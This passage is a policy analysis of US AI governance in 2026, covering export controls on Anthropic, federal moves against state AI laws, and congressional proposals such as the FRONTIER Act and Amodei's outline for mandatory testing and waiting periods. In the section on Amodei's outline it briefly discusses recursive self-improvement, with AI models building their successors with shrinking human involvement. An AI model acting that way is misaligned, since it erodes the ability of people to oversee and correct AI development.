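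The events of June fit Frazier and Rozenshtein's warning better than Sacks's. The Commerce Department improvised with an export-control law to act against Anthropic, much as they had feared, and Sacks himself defended the decision. The voluntary review did not yet exist, but Trump had already signed the order, so having an order in place did not prevent the overreach. Frazier and Rozenshtein also wanted rules that people could see and contest, which a secret framework does not provide. Sacks may still prove right about the framework itself, because outsiders cannot tell how officials treat a developer that does not take part.

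The evidence supports a narrower claim than Conner's. In June and July 2026, officials controlled when two companies could release their newest models to the public, much as a licensing authority would. That is too little evidence to show that a lasting system exists, and since August there has been one publicly known review and no known refusal.

In some ways a real licence would be better for developers, because a licensing statute would normally tell them what standard to meet and let them appeal the decision. Conner also worries about favouritism, and imagines officials choosing the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election and leaving out its Democratic counterpart. There is no sign that anyone has done this, but under the current arrangement officials could do it without telling the public.

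### The 2023 commitments and changes of officials

Biden had tried voluntary promises first. In July 2023 seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made safety commitments at the White House, including testing models before release, with help from outside experts, and protecting unreleased model weights. As in 2026, the commitments carried no penalties. Sanger finds the two agreements closely alike because both presidents, with regulation unable to keep up with new models, relied on companies to monitor themselves.

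The main difference is that Biden followed the 2023 commitments with Executive Order 14110. Ben Buchanan, who helped write the commitments, told Sanger that Biden did this because his team knew promises would not be enough. The pressure on companies in 2023 therefore came mostly from the prospect of regulation. In 2026 Trump ruled out licensing on paper, and the pressure came from powers his officials had already used against one developer.

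Trump cancelled Biden's order in January 2025 but did not need to cancel the commitments, because they were the companies' own promises. They were meant to last until regulation covered the same issues, and none did. But the White House team that had negotiated them, and might have complained if a company fell short, was gone. Four of the seven companies made similar promises to Trump three years after the original ones, which suggests that such promises are easy to carry from one president to the next, partly because they require so little of the companies.

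The 2026 arrangements could change more quietly. A new NSA director could raise or lower the threshold for a covered frontier model, and the public might never find out. A later president could stop the reviews by leaving the jobs unfilled, or continue the reviews but choose different trusted partners. The powers that made companies cooperate do not depend on who holds these offices. The next commerce secretary, for example, will be able to send the same kind of letter that Lutnick sent to Anthropic.

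## Federal executive action against state AI laws

The commerce secretary can use a single letter to stop a company from exporting a model, but has no comparable power over a state legislature. Federal statutes and treaties preempt, or override, state laws that conflict with them. Agency regulations can do the same, but only within powers Congress has given the agency, as the Supreme Court held in 1986. An executive order can preempt state law only where a statute gives the president that power, and no statute does so for AI.

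Trump first tried to block state AI laws through Congress. A 2025 budget bill contained a ten-year moratorium on enforcing them, but on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Supporters then failed to add the moratorium to a defence bill (Moriarty, 2026, *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction*). On 11 December 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14365 (Federal Register, 2025, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*). In it he told officials to sue states, publish a list of objectionable laws, withhold broadband money and look for older federal laws that might already override state laws.

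| Tool | Legal basis and its date | Deadline | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Justice Department task force | The Constitution, including the Fourteenth Amendment (1868), and existing federal regulations | 10 January 2026 | Created; the department has joined one known suit, against Colorado |
| Commerce Department list of "onerous" laws | A 1992 statute on the functions of its telecommunications agency | 11 March 2026 | No list reported |
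| Condition on broadband funds | The infrastructure law of 2021 | 11 March 2026 | No condition reported; states still waiting for the money |
| Federal Communications Commission (FCC) standard for AI disclosures | None named; the FCC's main statute dates from 1934 | 90 days after the list | Apparently waiting for the list |
| FTC statement on deception | The FTC Act of 1914, as amended in 1938 | 11 March 2026 | Proposed on 1 July; no final version reported |

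### The laws in dispute

Three states have passed laws aimed at frontier developers. Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026) summarises them. Colorado's law is about discrimination.

- California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and requires developers with over $500 million in annual revenue to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks. It also requires incident reports and protects whistleblowers.
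- New York's RAISE Act requires similar disclosures and incident reports, and creates an oversight office in the state's financial regulator.
- Illinois's SB 315 requires annual independent audits of developers' safeguards from 2028.
- Colorado's AI Act, as the state passed it in 2024, required companies that make or use AI for decisions such as hiring to take reasonable care to prevent "algorithmic discrimination".

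Colorado's law was the only state law Trump named in the order, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). He said the law might force models "to produce false results" in order to avoid unequal effects on protected groups.

### Fifty sets of rules

Trump also complained in the order that fifty sets of rules are hard to comply with, especially for start-ups, and that some states regulate conduct beyond their borders. The first complaint has some force, since states enacted 145 AI laws in 2025, over 50% more than the year before, according to figures that S&P Global cites. But it is weaker against the frontier laws, because California's main duty begins at $500 million in revenue, which hardly any start-up has.

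The complaint that state laws have effects beyond state borders is stronger. A developer usually trains one model and sells it everywhere, so a rule in one large state can shape the product for the whole country, including people who never voted for that state's legislators. S&P Global describes a letter in which Representatives Gabe Evans and Nick Langworthy, both Republicans, argue that the RAISE Act makes New York a "de facto national regulator".

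The states reply that they have filled a gap left by Congress. In a July 2026 comment to the FTC, the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office (2026) and its counterparts in 19 other states and the District of Columbia wrote that state consumer and civil rights laws have long applied to new technologies, including software. They added that other states and Congress have often used state laws as models.

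Frontier developers have partly accepted state regulation. Anthropic and OpenAI helped shape the New York and Illinois laws before they passed, and OpenAI's Chris Lehane has praised "reverse federalism", in which matching state laws set a national standard before Congress acts. The three state laws on frontier AI are similar enough that a company can largely prepare for them together. The objection to a patchwork of state laws is more convincing for the many laws on other uses of AI.

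### Suing the states

The attorney general created the AI Litigation Task Force on 9 January 2026, in a memo titled *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026). The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) noted in June that no other agency had met its deadline.

Trump suggested two main legal theories. One is that some state laws interfere with interstate commerce, which the Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate. The main obstacle to this theory is a 2023 ruling in which the Supreme Court upheld California's ban on selling pork from pigs kept in very small pens, although nearly all the pork came from other states. A state law that treats local and outside sellers alike is hard to challenge on this ground, and SB 53 applies equally to developers inside and outside California.

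The other theory is that existing federal regulations preempt state laws. But hardly any federal regulations apply to frontier developers, partly because the Trump administration left Biden's reporting rule unfinished. The administration weakened its own case against the states by removing federal regulation, since a binding federal rule with a sound basis in statute might have overridden some state requirements.

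The Justice Department's one known suit uses neither theory. Musk's company xAI sued Colorado on 9 April to block the AI Act before it took effect on 30 June, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law*. About two weeks later the Justice Department asked to join. It argued that Colorado violated the Fourteenth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection by making companies prevent unintentional differences in outcome between groups, such as races or sexes, and by exempting some discrimination meant to increase "diversity". Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law* describes this as apparently the first federal attempt to strike down a state AI law since the order.

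The first argument, if accepted, would also threaten federal law. Since 1971 the Supreme Court has read federal employment law to forbid some practices that disadvantage a protected group without a business need, even if the employer did not intend the disadvantage. Congress wrote that rule into statute in 1991, and the Court has never held it unconstitutional. The argument about the diversity exemption is narrower and probably stronger, because an exemption for deliberate unequal treatment is easier to attack than a duty to avoid unintended harm.

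No court appears to have ruled on either argument. Colorado repealed and re-enacted its law in a different form on 14 May, before the original took effect, so a judge would have had little left to block.

Litigation is slow. JD Supra's *Inside the DOJ’s New AI Litigation Task Force* points out that creating the task force changed no company's legal duties, because only a court can set a state law aside. But litigation is the only one of these tools whose results could easily outlast Trump's presidency, since a later administration could not undo a Supreme Court ruling that laws like Colorado's are unconstitutional.

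### The missing list

Trump told the Commerce Department to identify "onerous" state AI laws that conflict with his policy of a "minimally burdensome" national framework. The list had to include laws that make models alter "truthful outputs" and laws that may unconstitutionally force companies to disclose information. SB 53 and the RAISE Act could fall into the second group.

The statute Trump cited for the list sets out the work of the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the part of the Commerce Department that advises presidents on communications policy. That is probably enough authority to publish an opinion about state laws. Because the list would only be an opinion, it would have no legal effect on the laws in it.

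The list matters because other steps depend on it. The FCC's 90-day clock starts only when Commerce publishes the list, so Commerce's delay has also held up the FCC's proceeding. The FCC might not have had the power to go much further anyway. Robinson+Cole's *State AG’s Oppose FCC’s Efforts to Preempt State Laws Regulating AI* reports that a bipartisan group of 23 attorneys general had already told the agency in December 2025 that it lacked authority to preempt state AI laws.

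Commerce also has not explained what "onerous" means. At an April hearing, Senator Brian Schatz asked Howard Lutnick whether states should avoid legislating on AI. Lutnick answered that everyone should work together on "best practices" to avoid a patchwork, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Lutnick Aiming for Non-Deployment Guidance ‘Over the Next Two Months’* (2026).

### The broadband money

Congress created the $42.45 billion Broadband Equity, Access and Deployment (BEAD) programme in 2021. After states planned their networks, partly under the Trump administration's cheaper rules, about $21 billion remained. States had expected to spend much of it on training, help with getting online and similar uses. Trump told NTIA to make states with onerous AI laws ineligible for these "non-deployment" funds "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law". He also asked other agencies whether they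 could make discretionary grants depend on a state's promise not to enforce such a law while it had the money.

The legal theory is that NTIA has some discretion over the leftover funds and may use that discretion to protect the programme's purpose. Trump therefore told the agency to explain how conflicting AI laws threaten broadband networks and the applications that run on them. The link is weak, because whether a developer in San Francisco publishes a safety plan has little bearing on whether a farm in Missouri gets a fibre connection.

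In a March 2026 letter quoted in Broadband Breakfast (*Roth* 2026), three senior House Democrats called the condition "blatantly unlawful" and an impoundment, meaning a refusal to spend money that Congress has appropriated. Congress said nothing about AI when it set the terms of the programme, and Trump's order on "sanctuary" cities failed in court in 2018 because of a similar gap. A state could add that the moratorium the Senate rejected in 2025 also used BEAD money as leverage. In the steel seizure case, Justice Black ruled against Truman partly because Congress had earlier considered and rejected a power to seize plants.

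No court has had to decide, because NTIA has not issued the condition. It missed the March deadline and then Lutnick's April estimate of two more months. Broadband Breakfast's *Some Remaining BEAD Funds to be Used on New Bidding Round* (2026) reports that on 3 September the agency announced a new round of construction for places that still lacked service, but left other uses of the money and the names of any excluded states to later guidance. Senators of both parties were still asking for that guidance at the end of September, according to *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds* (Keith, 2026). Bamer's *Feds offer new agreement framework for states working with satellite providers* reports that in late November Nebraska had received about $57 million of its original $405 million award and did not know whether it would get the rest.

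So far, the administration has withheld the money from states generally, regardless of their AI laws. As a result, a state with a strict law has no clear decision to challenge, and a state considering one cannot know what it would lose.

### Does state law require deception?

The FTC's theory is the most ambitious of the five. The FTC Act of 1914 banned unfair methods of competition, and Congress added the ban on "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in 1938. The FTC is stretching the statute by using the 1938 ban to argue that a state law is invalid.

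The FTC voted 2–0 to seek comments on its proposed statement, nearly four months after the deadline. Mondaq's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws* sets out the reasoning, which goes roughly like this:

1. AI companies tell customers, directly or by implication, that their systems aim to give the best output they can.
2. Customers believe this and rarely check the answers.
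3. A company that secretly steers its system towards some other goal therefore deceives them, whatever its motive.
4. A state law that makes a company do this conflicts with the FTC Act, which overrides it.

Suppose a developer trains a hiring tool on a company's past employees, most of them young, and the tool gives low scores to applicants over 50. The developer then adjusts the scores to comply with Colorado's original duty to prevent discrimination.

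If the tool had underrated older applicants, the adjustment makes it more accurate and no one has reason to complain. If the adjustment instead lowers the tool's share of correct predictions about who will do well from 80% to 78%, an employer who doesn't know about the change might be misled. But the developer can tell the employer what it changed and why. The FTC itself accepts that a clear disclosure changes what customers expect, so the developer can then obey both laws.

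Sayyed (2026) makes this objection in *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission’s Proposed Policy Statement*, and it seems decisive for Colorado. Deception depends on a mismatch between what a company says and what it does, and Colorado did not require that mismatch. A true conflict would arise if a state ordered a company to alter answers and also forbade it to say so. Colorado's original act did nearly the opposite by requiring developers to publish a summary of how they managed the risk of discrimination.

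The FTC wants more than a disclosure in the terms of service. Mondaq's *FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement On AI Accuracy* explains that a disclosure would have to be prominent and persistent enough to change people's expectations. That could inconvenience a company that advertises its product as objective, but Sayyed argues that this kind of burden does not amount to a conflict between the two laws.

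Another problem with the theory is that it would also apply to changes that federal law requires. In 2023 the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission settled with a company whose software automatically rejected job applicants above a certain age. A developer who changes such a tool to comply with federal law steers its output just as Colorado's law might require. The overlap is even closer under Colorado's replacement act, which, according to Moriarty, holds AI tools to existing federal and state civil rights laws.

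A policy statement is only guidance, so it would not give legal effect to even a sound argument. Courts give little weight to an agency's views on preemption when the agency has not gone through formal rulemaking. After comments closed on 31 July, PYMNTS's *The FTC Is Coming for AI’s Honesty Problem* reported that the FTC had set no date for a final version.

The theory hardly applies to the frontier laws, because SB 53 and the RAISE Act mainly require companies to publish and report information, not to change a model's answers. To challenge these laws, the administration would need its other argument, that compulsory disclosure violates the First Amendment. Courts generally let governments require businesses to disclose factual and uncontroversial information, though a developer might argue that a forecast of catastrophe is not factual or uncontroversial. The argument would also be awkward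 for the administration because its own FTC expects companies to make prominent disclosures.

### What the states changed

Colorado retreated furthest, but federal pressure was only one cause. After objections from industry, the legislature had postponed the state's AI act from February to June 2026 before Trump signed his order. Efforts to amend the act were under way when xAI sued. The Justice Department joined the case less than three weeks before the state replaced the law, which may have hastened a change that was coming anyway.

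New York went ahead with the RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed about a week after Trump's order. She had negotiated changes that brought it closer to California's SB 53. Illinois passed its audit requirement after the order, and California has kept its law.

The clearest effects were on pending bills in two Republican-controlled states. In Missouri, Republican state senator Joe Nicola proposed that a person or company always be liable for harm caused by an AI model. Colleagues hesitated because they feared losing $900 million in broadband money. Louisiana legislators dropped or stopped work on four bills after the governor's office told them that the White House opposed the bills. Broadband Breakfast's *Missouri Lawmakers Fear AI Bill Could Jeopardize Non-Deployment Funds* (2026) reports both cases and an NTIA official's assurance that the agency was targeting only a "handful"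 of laws. The threat seems to have mainly influenced legislators who already had political reasons to listen to Trump, and it did so without a list of targeted laws, a funding condition or a ruling.

Federal pressure had a modest effect nationally. Tech Policy Press' *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (2026) reports that 29 states had enacted AI laws in 2026 by about the middle of the year. It suggests that federal pressure may have reduced the number of states passing AI regulation without greatly reducing the number of laws.

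### State law and continuity

State law restored part of the federal policy that Trump revoked. California uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations as Biden's order, but its requirements took effect in January 2026, almost a year after Trump revoked that order. They also call for public plans instead of confidential reports to the federal government. California has no equivalent of the NSA's classified tests or the Commerce Department's control over exports.

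Since then, state rules have been steadier than federal policy. Federal officials changed course on frontier models several times in 2026, while SB 53's requirements stayed the same. State law could also preserve some of what companies have promised Trump. Any president could let the outside audits in the White House accord lapse, but Illinois will require annual audits starting in 2028.

The state frontier AI laws may have held steady as much because of the companies as because of the states. Anthropic and OpenAI helped negotiate two of the three laws, and none of the three appears to have faced a federal lawsuit. Colorado's law, which xAI fought, never took effect in its original form. The frontier laws have also existed for less than two years, all under one president, and Congress could override them all with one statute.

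## Ways to make AI policy outlast an administration

An act of Congress could bind the next president, unlike any of the federal orders, letters and accords on AI since 2023. A mistaken policy does more harm if it lasts, though people who want stronger AI policy often treat durability as an obvious gain.

### The case for lasting policy

An AI policy can fail before anyone revokes it, because some of the work it depends on pays off only if the policy lasts. In a hypothetical case, a company is considering spending $100 million on a laboratory to audit frontier models, and expects to earn $30 million a year from it for five years. If the law requiring audits is certain to stay in force, the company gets back $150 million. If there is a 60% chance that a new president will end the requirement after two years, the expected return falls to $96 million and the company does not build the laboratory.

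A government AI testing programme needs years to recruit specialists, build secure laboratories and run comparable tests on successive models. The specialists can earn more elsewhere, and have less reason to stay if they expect the next president to close the programme.

A lasting rule also makes promises easier to believe. A developer that slows down for safety falls behind unless its rivals slow down too. The Business Times' *'Beyond our control'* reports that Anthropic recently postponed the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the delay "very substantial" in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. He argues that voluntary commitments are too fragile because the public is at risk if even one company backs out.

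The government's own promises are no more binding. When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the export controls on Anthropic's models, he kept the right to reimpose them if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments. Spencer Fane's *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules* (2026) notes that he gave no criteria for reimposing them, which makes it hard for Anthropic or its customers to plan.

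### The case against

Early rules for a new technology are often wrong. In 2025 Anthropic mostly supported transparency laws because the risks of AI were not yet clear enough for precise regulation, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. By June 2026 its CEO, Dario Amodei, thought the risks were "clearly here" and wanted binding technical tests, modelled on those for aircraft. If Congress had written a detailed and permanent law in 2025, even its supporters might have wanted a different one a year later.

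The other objection is that policy built to last is harder for later voters to change. The ten-year moratorium on state AI laws that the Senate rejected in July 2025 would have lasted until 2035. Lau and colleagues report that more than half of the voters in an NBC exit poll in November 2026 said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice of candidates. If the moratorium had passed, the Congress elected that month could not have repealed it without Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses. People who want AI policy to last are usually thinking of policy they support, but the same methods would also protect policy they oppose.

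### Institutions and rules

Congress could avoid much of this conflict by making an institution durable and leaving the rules it applies open to change. The institution would be an office with staff, money, secure computers, a right to inspect companies and a procedure for making decisions. Its rules might include a computing threshold or a list of required tests. Congress created the Federal Aviation Agency in 1958, for example, and the agency and its successor have rewritten their safety rules many times since.

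Anthropic (2026) proposed something similar for AI in a June framework. Its duties would apply to developers that train models using more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. The company wants the government to review these criteria at least once a year and eventually replace the computing threshold with one based on what models can do, since dangerous models will probably need less computing power over time.

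Under this design, an official who can correct a rule can also make it ineffective. If a regulator may raise a threshold, a hostile one can raise it until no model qualifies. Congress could set a limit that the regulator may not cross, or require notice and comment for every change, but those restrictions would also slow legitimate corrections. How much discretion Congress should leave the regulator depends on whether it is more worried about outdated rules or hostile officials.

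### How long statutes last

Statutes are harder to repeal than executive orders, but they are not permanent. In *After Enactment* (2010), Berry, Burden and Howell tracked every federal domestic programme established between 1971 and 2003. They found that programmes were more likely to end or lose funding as the party balance in Congress shifted from what it had been when they were created. A programme passed with one party's votes is therefore at risk if the other party wins Congress.

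In *Change, Continuity, and the Evolution of the Law* (2008), Maltzman and Shipan found that Congress was more likely to amend a major postwar law if it had passed under divided government, probably because compromises leave both sides wanting further changes. An amendment may strengthen a law or weaken it, so the finding does not mean such laws fail. But it suggests that Congress would later revise an AI law passed in 2027 or 2028. Neither study concerns AI, and both describe averages over many kinds of policy.

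Passing a statute is the harder part. In 2024, a Senate working group recommended that the government spend at least $32 billion on AI over three years, but little followed. "We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment," Senator Mark Warner said in Boston 25 News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation*.

A president can also decline to enforce a statute. Congress voted in 2024 to ban TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold it, and the Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025. On his first day back in office, Trump told the Justice Department not to enforce the law for 75 days. He later extended the pause several times, so the app stayed on people's phones even though the law was still in force.

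### Sunset clauses

A sunset clause makes a law easier to pass, because sceptics know it will end unless Congress votes again. It also forces Congress to review the law once there is evidence about how it works. The drawback is that the policy ends if Congress does nothing. In 1994 Congress banned many semi-automatic rifles for ten years, and the ban ended in 2004 because Congress did not renew it.

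A law can also lapse when hardly anyone wants it to, as the Defense Production Act did in 2025. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects companies that share information about cyberattacks, lapsed at the same time and for the same reason. A June 2026 House proposal on AI would extend the 2015 act to fiscal year 2035, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026).

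### Trump v. Slaughter

For most of the past century, Congress's standard way to keep a regulator at some distance from the president was to give the job to a commission whose members served fixed terms. The president could remove them only for a good reason, such as neglect of duty. The Supreme Court approved this arrangement for the FTC in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935). The political scientist David Lewis found in 2002 that 62% of agencies created since 1946 had ceased to exist by 1997, but in later work he found that agencies insulated from presidential control tended to last longer.

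In 2025 Trump fired Rebecca Slaughter, a Democratic FTC commissioner, without claiming she had done anything wrong. In June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled for him, six to three, in *Trump v. Slaughter*. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* explains that the decision overruled *Humphrey's Executor* and struck down the commissioners' protection from being fired without cause. According to DLA Piper's (2026) summary, Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives the executive power to the president, who must be able to supervise and remove the people who exercise it.

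Roberts also defended the result as democratic. If the president can remove such officials, he wrote, they stay "accountable to the President, and the President to the people" (quoted in Democracy Docket's *Shattering decades of precedent, Supreme Court expands Trump’s dismissal powers*). This is a constitutional version of the argument against durable policy. The argument is strongest for broad choices, such as how much risk to accept for faster progress. It is weaker for factual judgements, such as whether a model can hack into a bank, because voters gain little from a president's power to fire the person who reports the finding.

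Roberts accepted that some offices do not exercise executive power and gave the courts and the Federal Reserve as examples, according to Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026). An AI commission that could fine a developer or stop a release would almost certainly exercise executive power. An office that only tested models and published the results would have a better claim to protection, though no court has said such a claim would succeed.

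Congress can still require Senate confirmation, expert qualifications and written reasons for each decision. It can also make an agency publish its test results, so that a president who fires the director cannot easily hide what the tests found. These measures make interfering politically riskier, but they do not prevent it.

### Money

An agency with its own income does not need to ask Congress for money every year. Congress lets the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau draw funds from the Federal Reserve, an arrangement the Supreme Court upheld in 2024. This protected the bureau from hostile appropriations committees, but it did not stop the acting director from telling the Federal Reserve in February 2025 that the bureau needed no more money for the time being. That summer Republicans in Congress roughly halved the limit on what the bureau could draw, using a budget procedure that avoids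 the filibuster.

Funding matters more for AI than for many subjects because testing models takes scarce staff and a lot of computing power. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a proposal to make developers submit new models to CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre. Under the proposal, a developer could release its model if CAISI had not finished testing it by a deadline. A president could therefore cut CAISI's staff until it could not finish tests in time, and developers would only have to wait briefly before releasing their models, even though the law had not changed.

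### Standards and promises

Technical standards can survive a change of president because companies build them into products and contracts, and need nobody's permission to keep using them. Bad standards last for the same reason. In 2006 NIST published a method for generating random numbers, which encryption depends on. Researchers warned the next year that it might contain a back door. NIST withdrew the method only in 2014, after leaked documents suggested that the NSA had put one there.

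Contracts bind the government more firmly than executive orders, but the usual penalty for breaking one is money. In the 1980s federal regulators persuaded healthy savings banks to take over failing ones by promising them favourable accounting rules. Congress abolished those rules in 1989. The Supreme Court held in *United States v. Winstar* (1996) that the government owed the banks damages, but the new law stayed in force. A contract that promised AI developers stable testing rules for ten years would likewise make a change of policy expensive, but not prevent it.

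An international agreement can make a policy harder to drop, because leaving the agreement would annoy other countries. A treaty needs the approval of two-thirds of the Senate, so presidents often make executive agreements instead, which their successors can leave. The United States joined the Paris climate agreement in 2016, left in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and left again in January 2026. A president may be able to leave even a treaty that the Senate approved, as George W. Bush did in 2002 when he withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty with Russia without asking Congress. An agreement on AI would probably last longer if Congress also wrote its requirements into domestic law.

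### The Obernolte–Trahan draft

On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Trump had signed his order on voluntary model reviews two days earlier. According to Mondaq, the two representatives argued that the order was not enough and that lasting rules would need an act of Congress.

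Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) describes a draft whose main duties would apply to companies that had trained a frontier model and had more than $500 million in annual revenue. These companies would have to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk. The draft defines this as a foreseeable risk that a model would contribute, in specified ways such as a cyberattack, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in property damage. Before releasing a model, the companies would have to publish the risks they had assessed and what they had done about them. Licensed auditors would check every six months that the companies followed their plans. The maximum penalty would be $1 million per violation per day.

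Developers would also have to report serious safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives were in immediate danger, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

Most of these duties already exist in state law or as promises to Trump. The draft would make them federal law, so a president could no longer drop them by losing interest in an accord. It would also establish CAISI by statute, with $300 million over three years. The centre's name and mission now depend on the commerce secretary. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) reports that the department has renamed it a second time, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

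Officials would keep considerable discretion over which auditors to license, how to judge a company's compliance and whether to seek penalties. The draft also appears to leave unchanged the export-control and procurement powers that officials used against Anthropic.

In exchange for the federal duties, states would lose the power to regulate how companies develop AI models, though they could still regulate how people use them. Trahan's office said the frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized". The preemption and the main federal duties would both expire after three years unless Congress renewed them.

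The shared expiry date could encourage a deal, because each side would have something to lose, but it would also make the draft much less durable than it looks. If Congress had passed it at the end of 2026, the duties would have ended in late 2029, less than a year into the next presidency. The state laws would ordinarily become enforceable again then, unless the states had repealed them.

Technology trade groups supported the draft, while the labour federation AFL-CIO and consumer groups opposed it. The leaders of a House Democratic commission on AI said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue" (Hendrix, 2026, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*).

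### From the draft to the FRONTIER Act

The sponsors then split the draft into smaller bills, because as many as eight committees would have had to consider the full draft. According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), eleven of these bills cleared the House Science Committee in July, but none had reached the floor by mid-September. The safety rules went into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced on 23 July.

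The new bill, the FRONTIER Act, is stricter in that it would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development in response to an "imminent catastrophic risk". It would also create an under secretary for AI security, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), which describes both provisions. No existing statute clearly gives the executive this power to suspend or restrict an American company's domestic work. The act would therefore reduce the president's control over some AI policy while also giving the president a new emergency power.

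According to *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, from the opinion newsletter Amuse on X, a company could ask for an administrative review, but courts could do little about a provisional order unless the company raised a constitutional claim. Such limited court review might be reasonable for an order lasting a few days, but Anthropic's experience in June suggests that even a short order can do most of its damage before a judge hears the case.

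The bill would also rely heavily on private assessors. Companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years would have to hire licensed organisations to judge whether their safety plans were adequate. The president could not fire these assessors the way he can fire a commissioner, so they would have some of the independence that agencies lost in *Slaughter*. But the Commerce Department would license them, and they would not be very independent if they expected to lose their licences for unwelcome findings.

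Trahan has since been rewriting the bill and may go ahead without Obernolte. Lau and colleagues report that her version would preempt only state laws weaker than the federal one, and would add audit and disclosure requirements for AI systems that help build new models.

### Amodei's outline

On 30 November 2026 Amodei published an early outline of a stronger law. He wrote that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law," according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), which reprints an Axios column. He considers a general pause in AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because it could let authoritarian states build advanced AI first.

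InfoCom's Greek report *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) and Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* describe five rules. Amodei left many details open, so the last column of the table is partly inference.

| Rule | What the law would settle | What officials would still decide |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessments | Developers must assess the risks of releasing a model, and of training or using it internally | Whether an assessment is good enough |
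| Independent testing | Government agencies or licensed outsiders must test the most advanced models | Who gets a licence, and what counts as failing |
| Embedded evaluators | Outside evaluators get about as much access to a company as its employees have | Which evaluators qualify |
| Waiting period | A stronger model may not help build later ones for 60 to 90 days | Which models count as stronger, and whether to extend the wait |
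| Safety thresholds | Safeguards must improve as models become more capable | Where the thresholds are, and whether to block training or release |

The waiting period would be the hardest of these rules for a hostile administration to weaken quietly, because it would apply automatically. It is meant to limit recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build their own successors with less and less human involvement. Even if training took no time, a 90-day wait would allow only about four generations of models a year, a 60-day wait about six, and a 14-day wait about 26. Anthropic now makes its own new frontier models wait 14 days, with an exception for safety research, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Enforcement would still be difficult, because the forbidden work would happen inside the companies, where the embedded evaluators might be the only outsiders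 who could see it.

The power to block training would give the government much more discretion than it has now. A statute could improve on Lutnick's letter to Anthropic by setting criteria and giving developers an appeal. But after *Slaughter*, the president could fire the head of any agency that held this power, and so could press that agency to approve a friendly company's model or stop a critic's. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the video start-up Argil, similarly objected that Amodei wrote at length about making AI safe but said nothing about controlling the officials who could switch it off. Judge Lin's finding that the Pentagon had punished Anthropic for its speech makes the objection hard to dismiss, although an appeals court saw the evidence differently.

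Other critics think the outline is too weak. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to ban superintelligence permanently. A ban would give officials less discretion over whether to allow it, but they would still have to decide which systems count as superintelligence.

### "Regulatory capture"

David Sacks, the former AI czar, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies were using regulation to protect themselves from competitors. He described the requirements as "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" and said they would not work for the many small, customised models that businesses use.

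Amodei and the House sponsors can partly answer Sacks, because their proposals exempt small developers. A start-up falls far below the $500 million threshold in the June draft and the $5 billion threshold in the FRONTIER Act. But exempting small developers reduces safety, because small models that anyone can download and modify can also be dangerous. A law that covered those models would fit Sacks's description much better.

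Capture could also happen less directly. If only a few organisations were licensed to assess models, a growing company might wait months for an appointment while its larger rivals already had assessors in place. The FRONTIER Act seems to account for this risk, because it would require the Government Accountability Office to study the assessor market every year. OpenAI's lobbyists support parts of the bill, which doesn't make those parts wrong but is a reason to check who would benefit from them.

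Sacks had made a different argument in September, when he told Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman that their companies had a "duopoly" at the frontier and could slow down without anyone's permission. Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026) reproduces the post. He was right that a company can slow itself down, as Anthropic has since done by delaying its next model. But Anthropic cannot slow down Google, which Freedom Bunker reports has released four frontier models since mid-October. Sacks also objected to any approval process that would replace product liability. Amodei's November outline meets that objection by keeping companies liable for harm even if they follow the rules.

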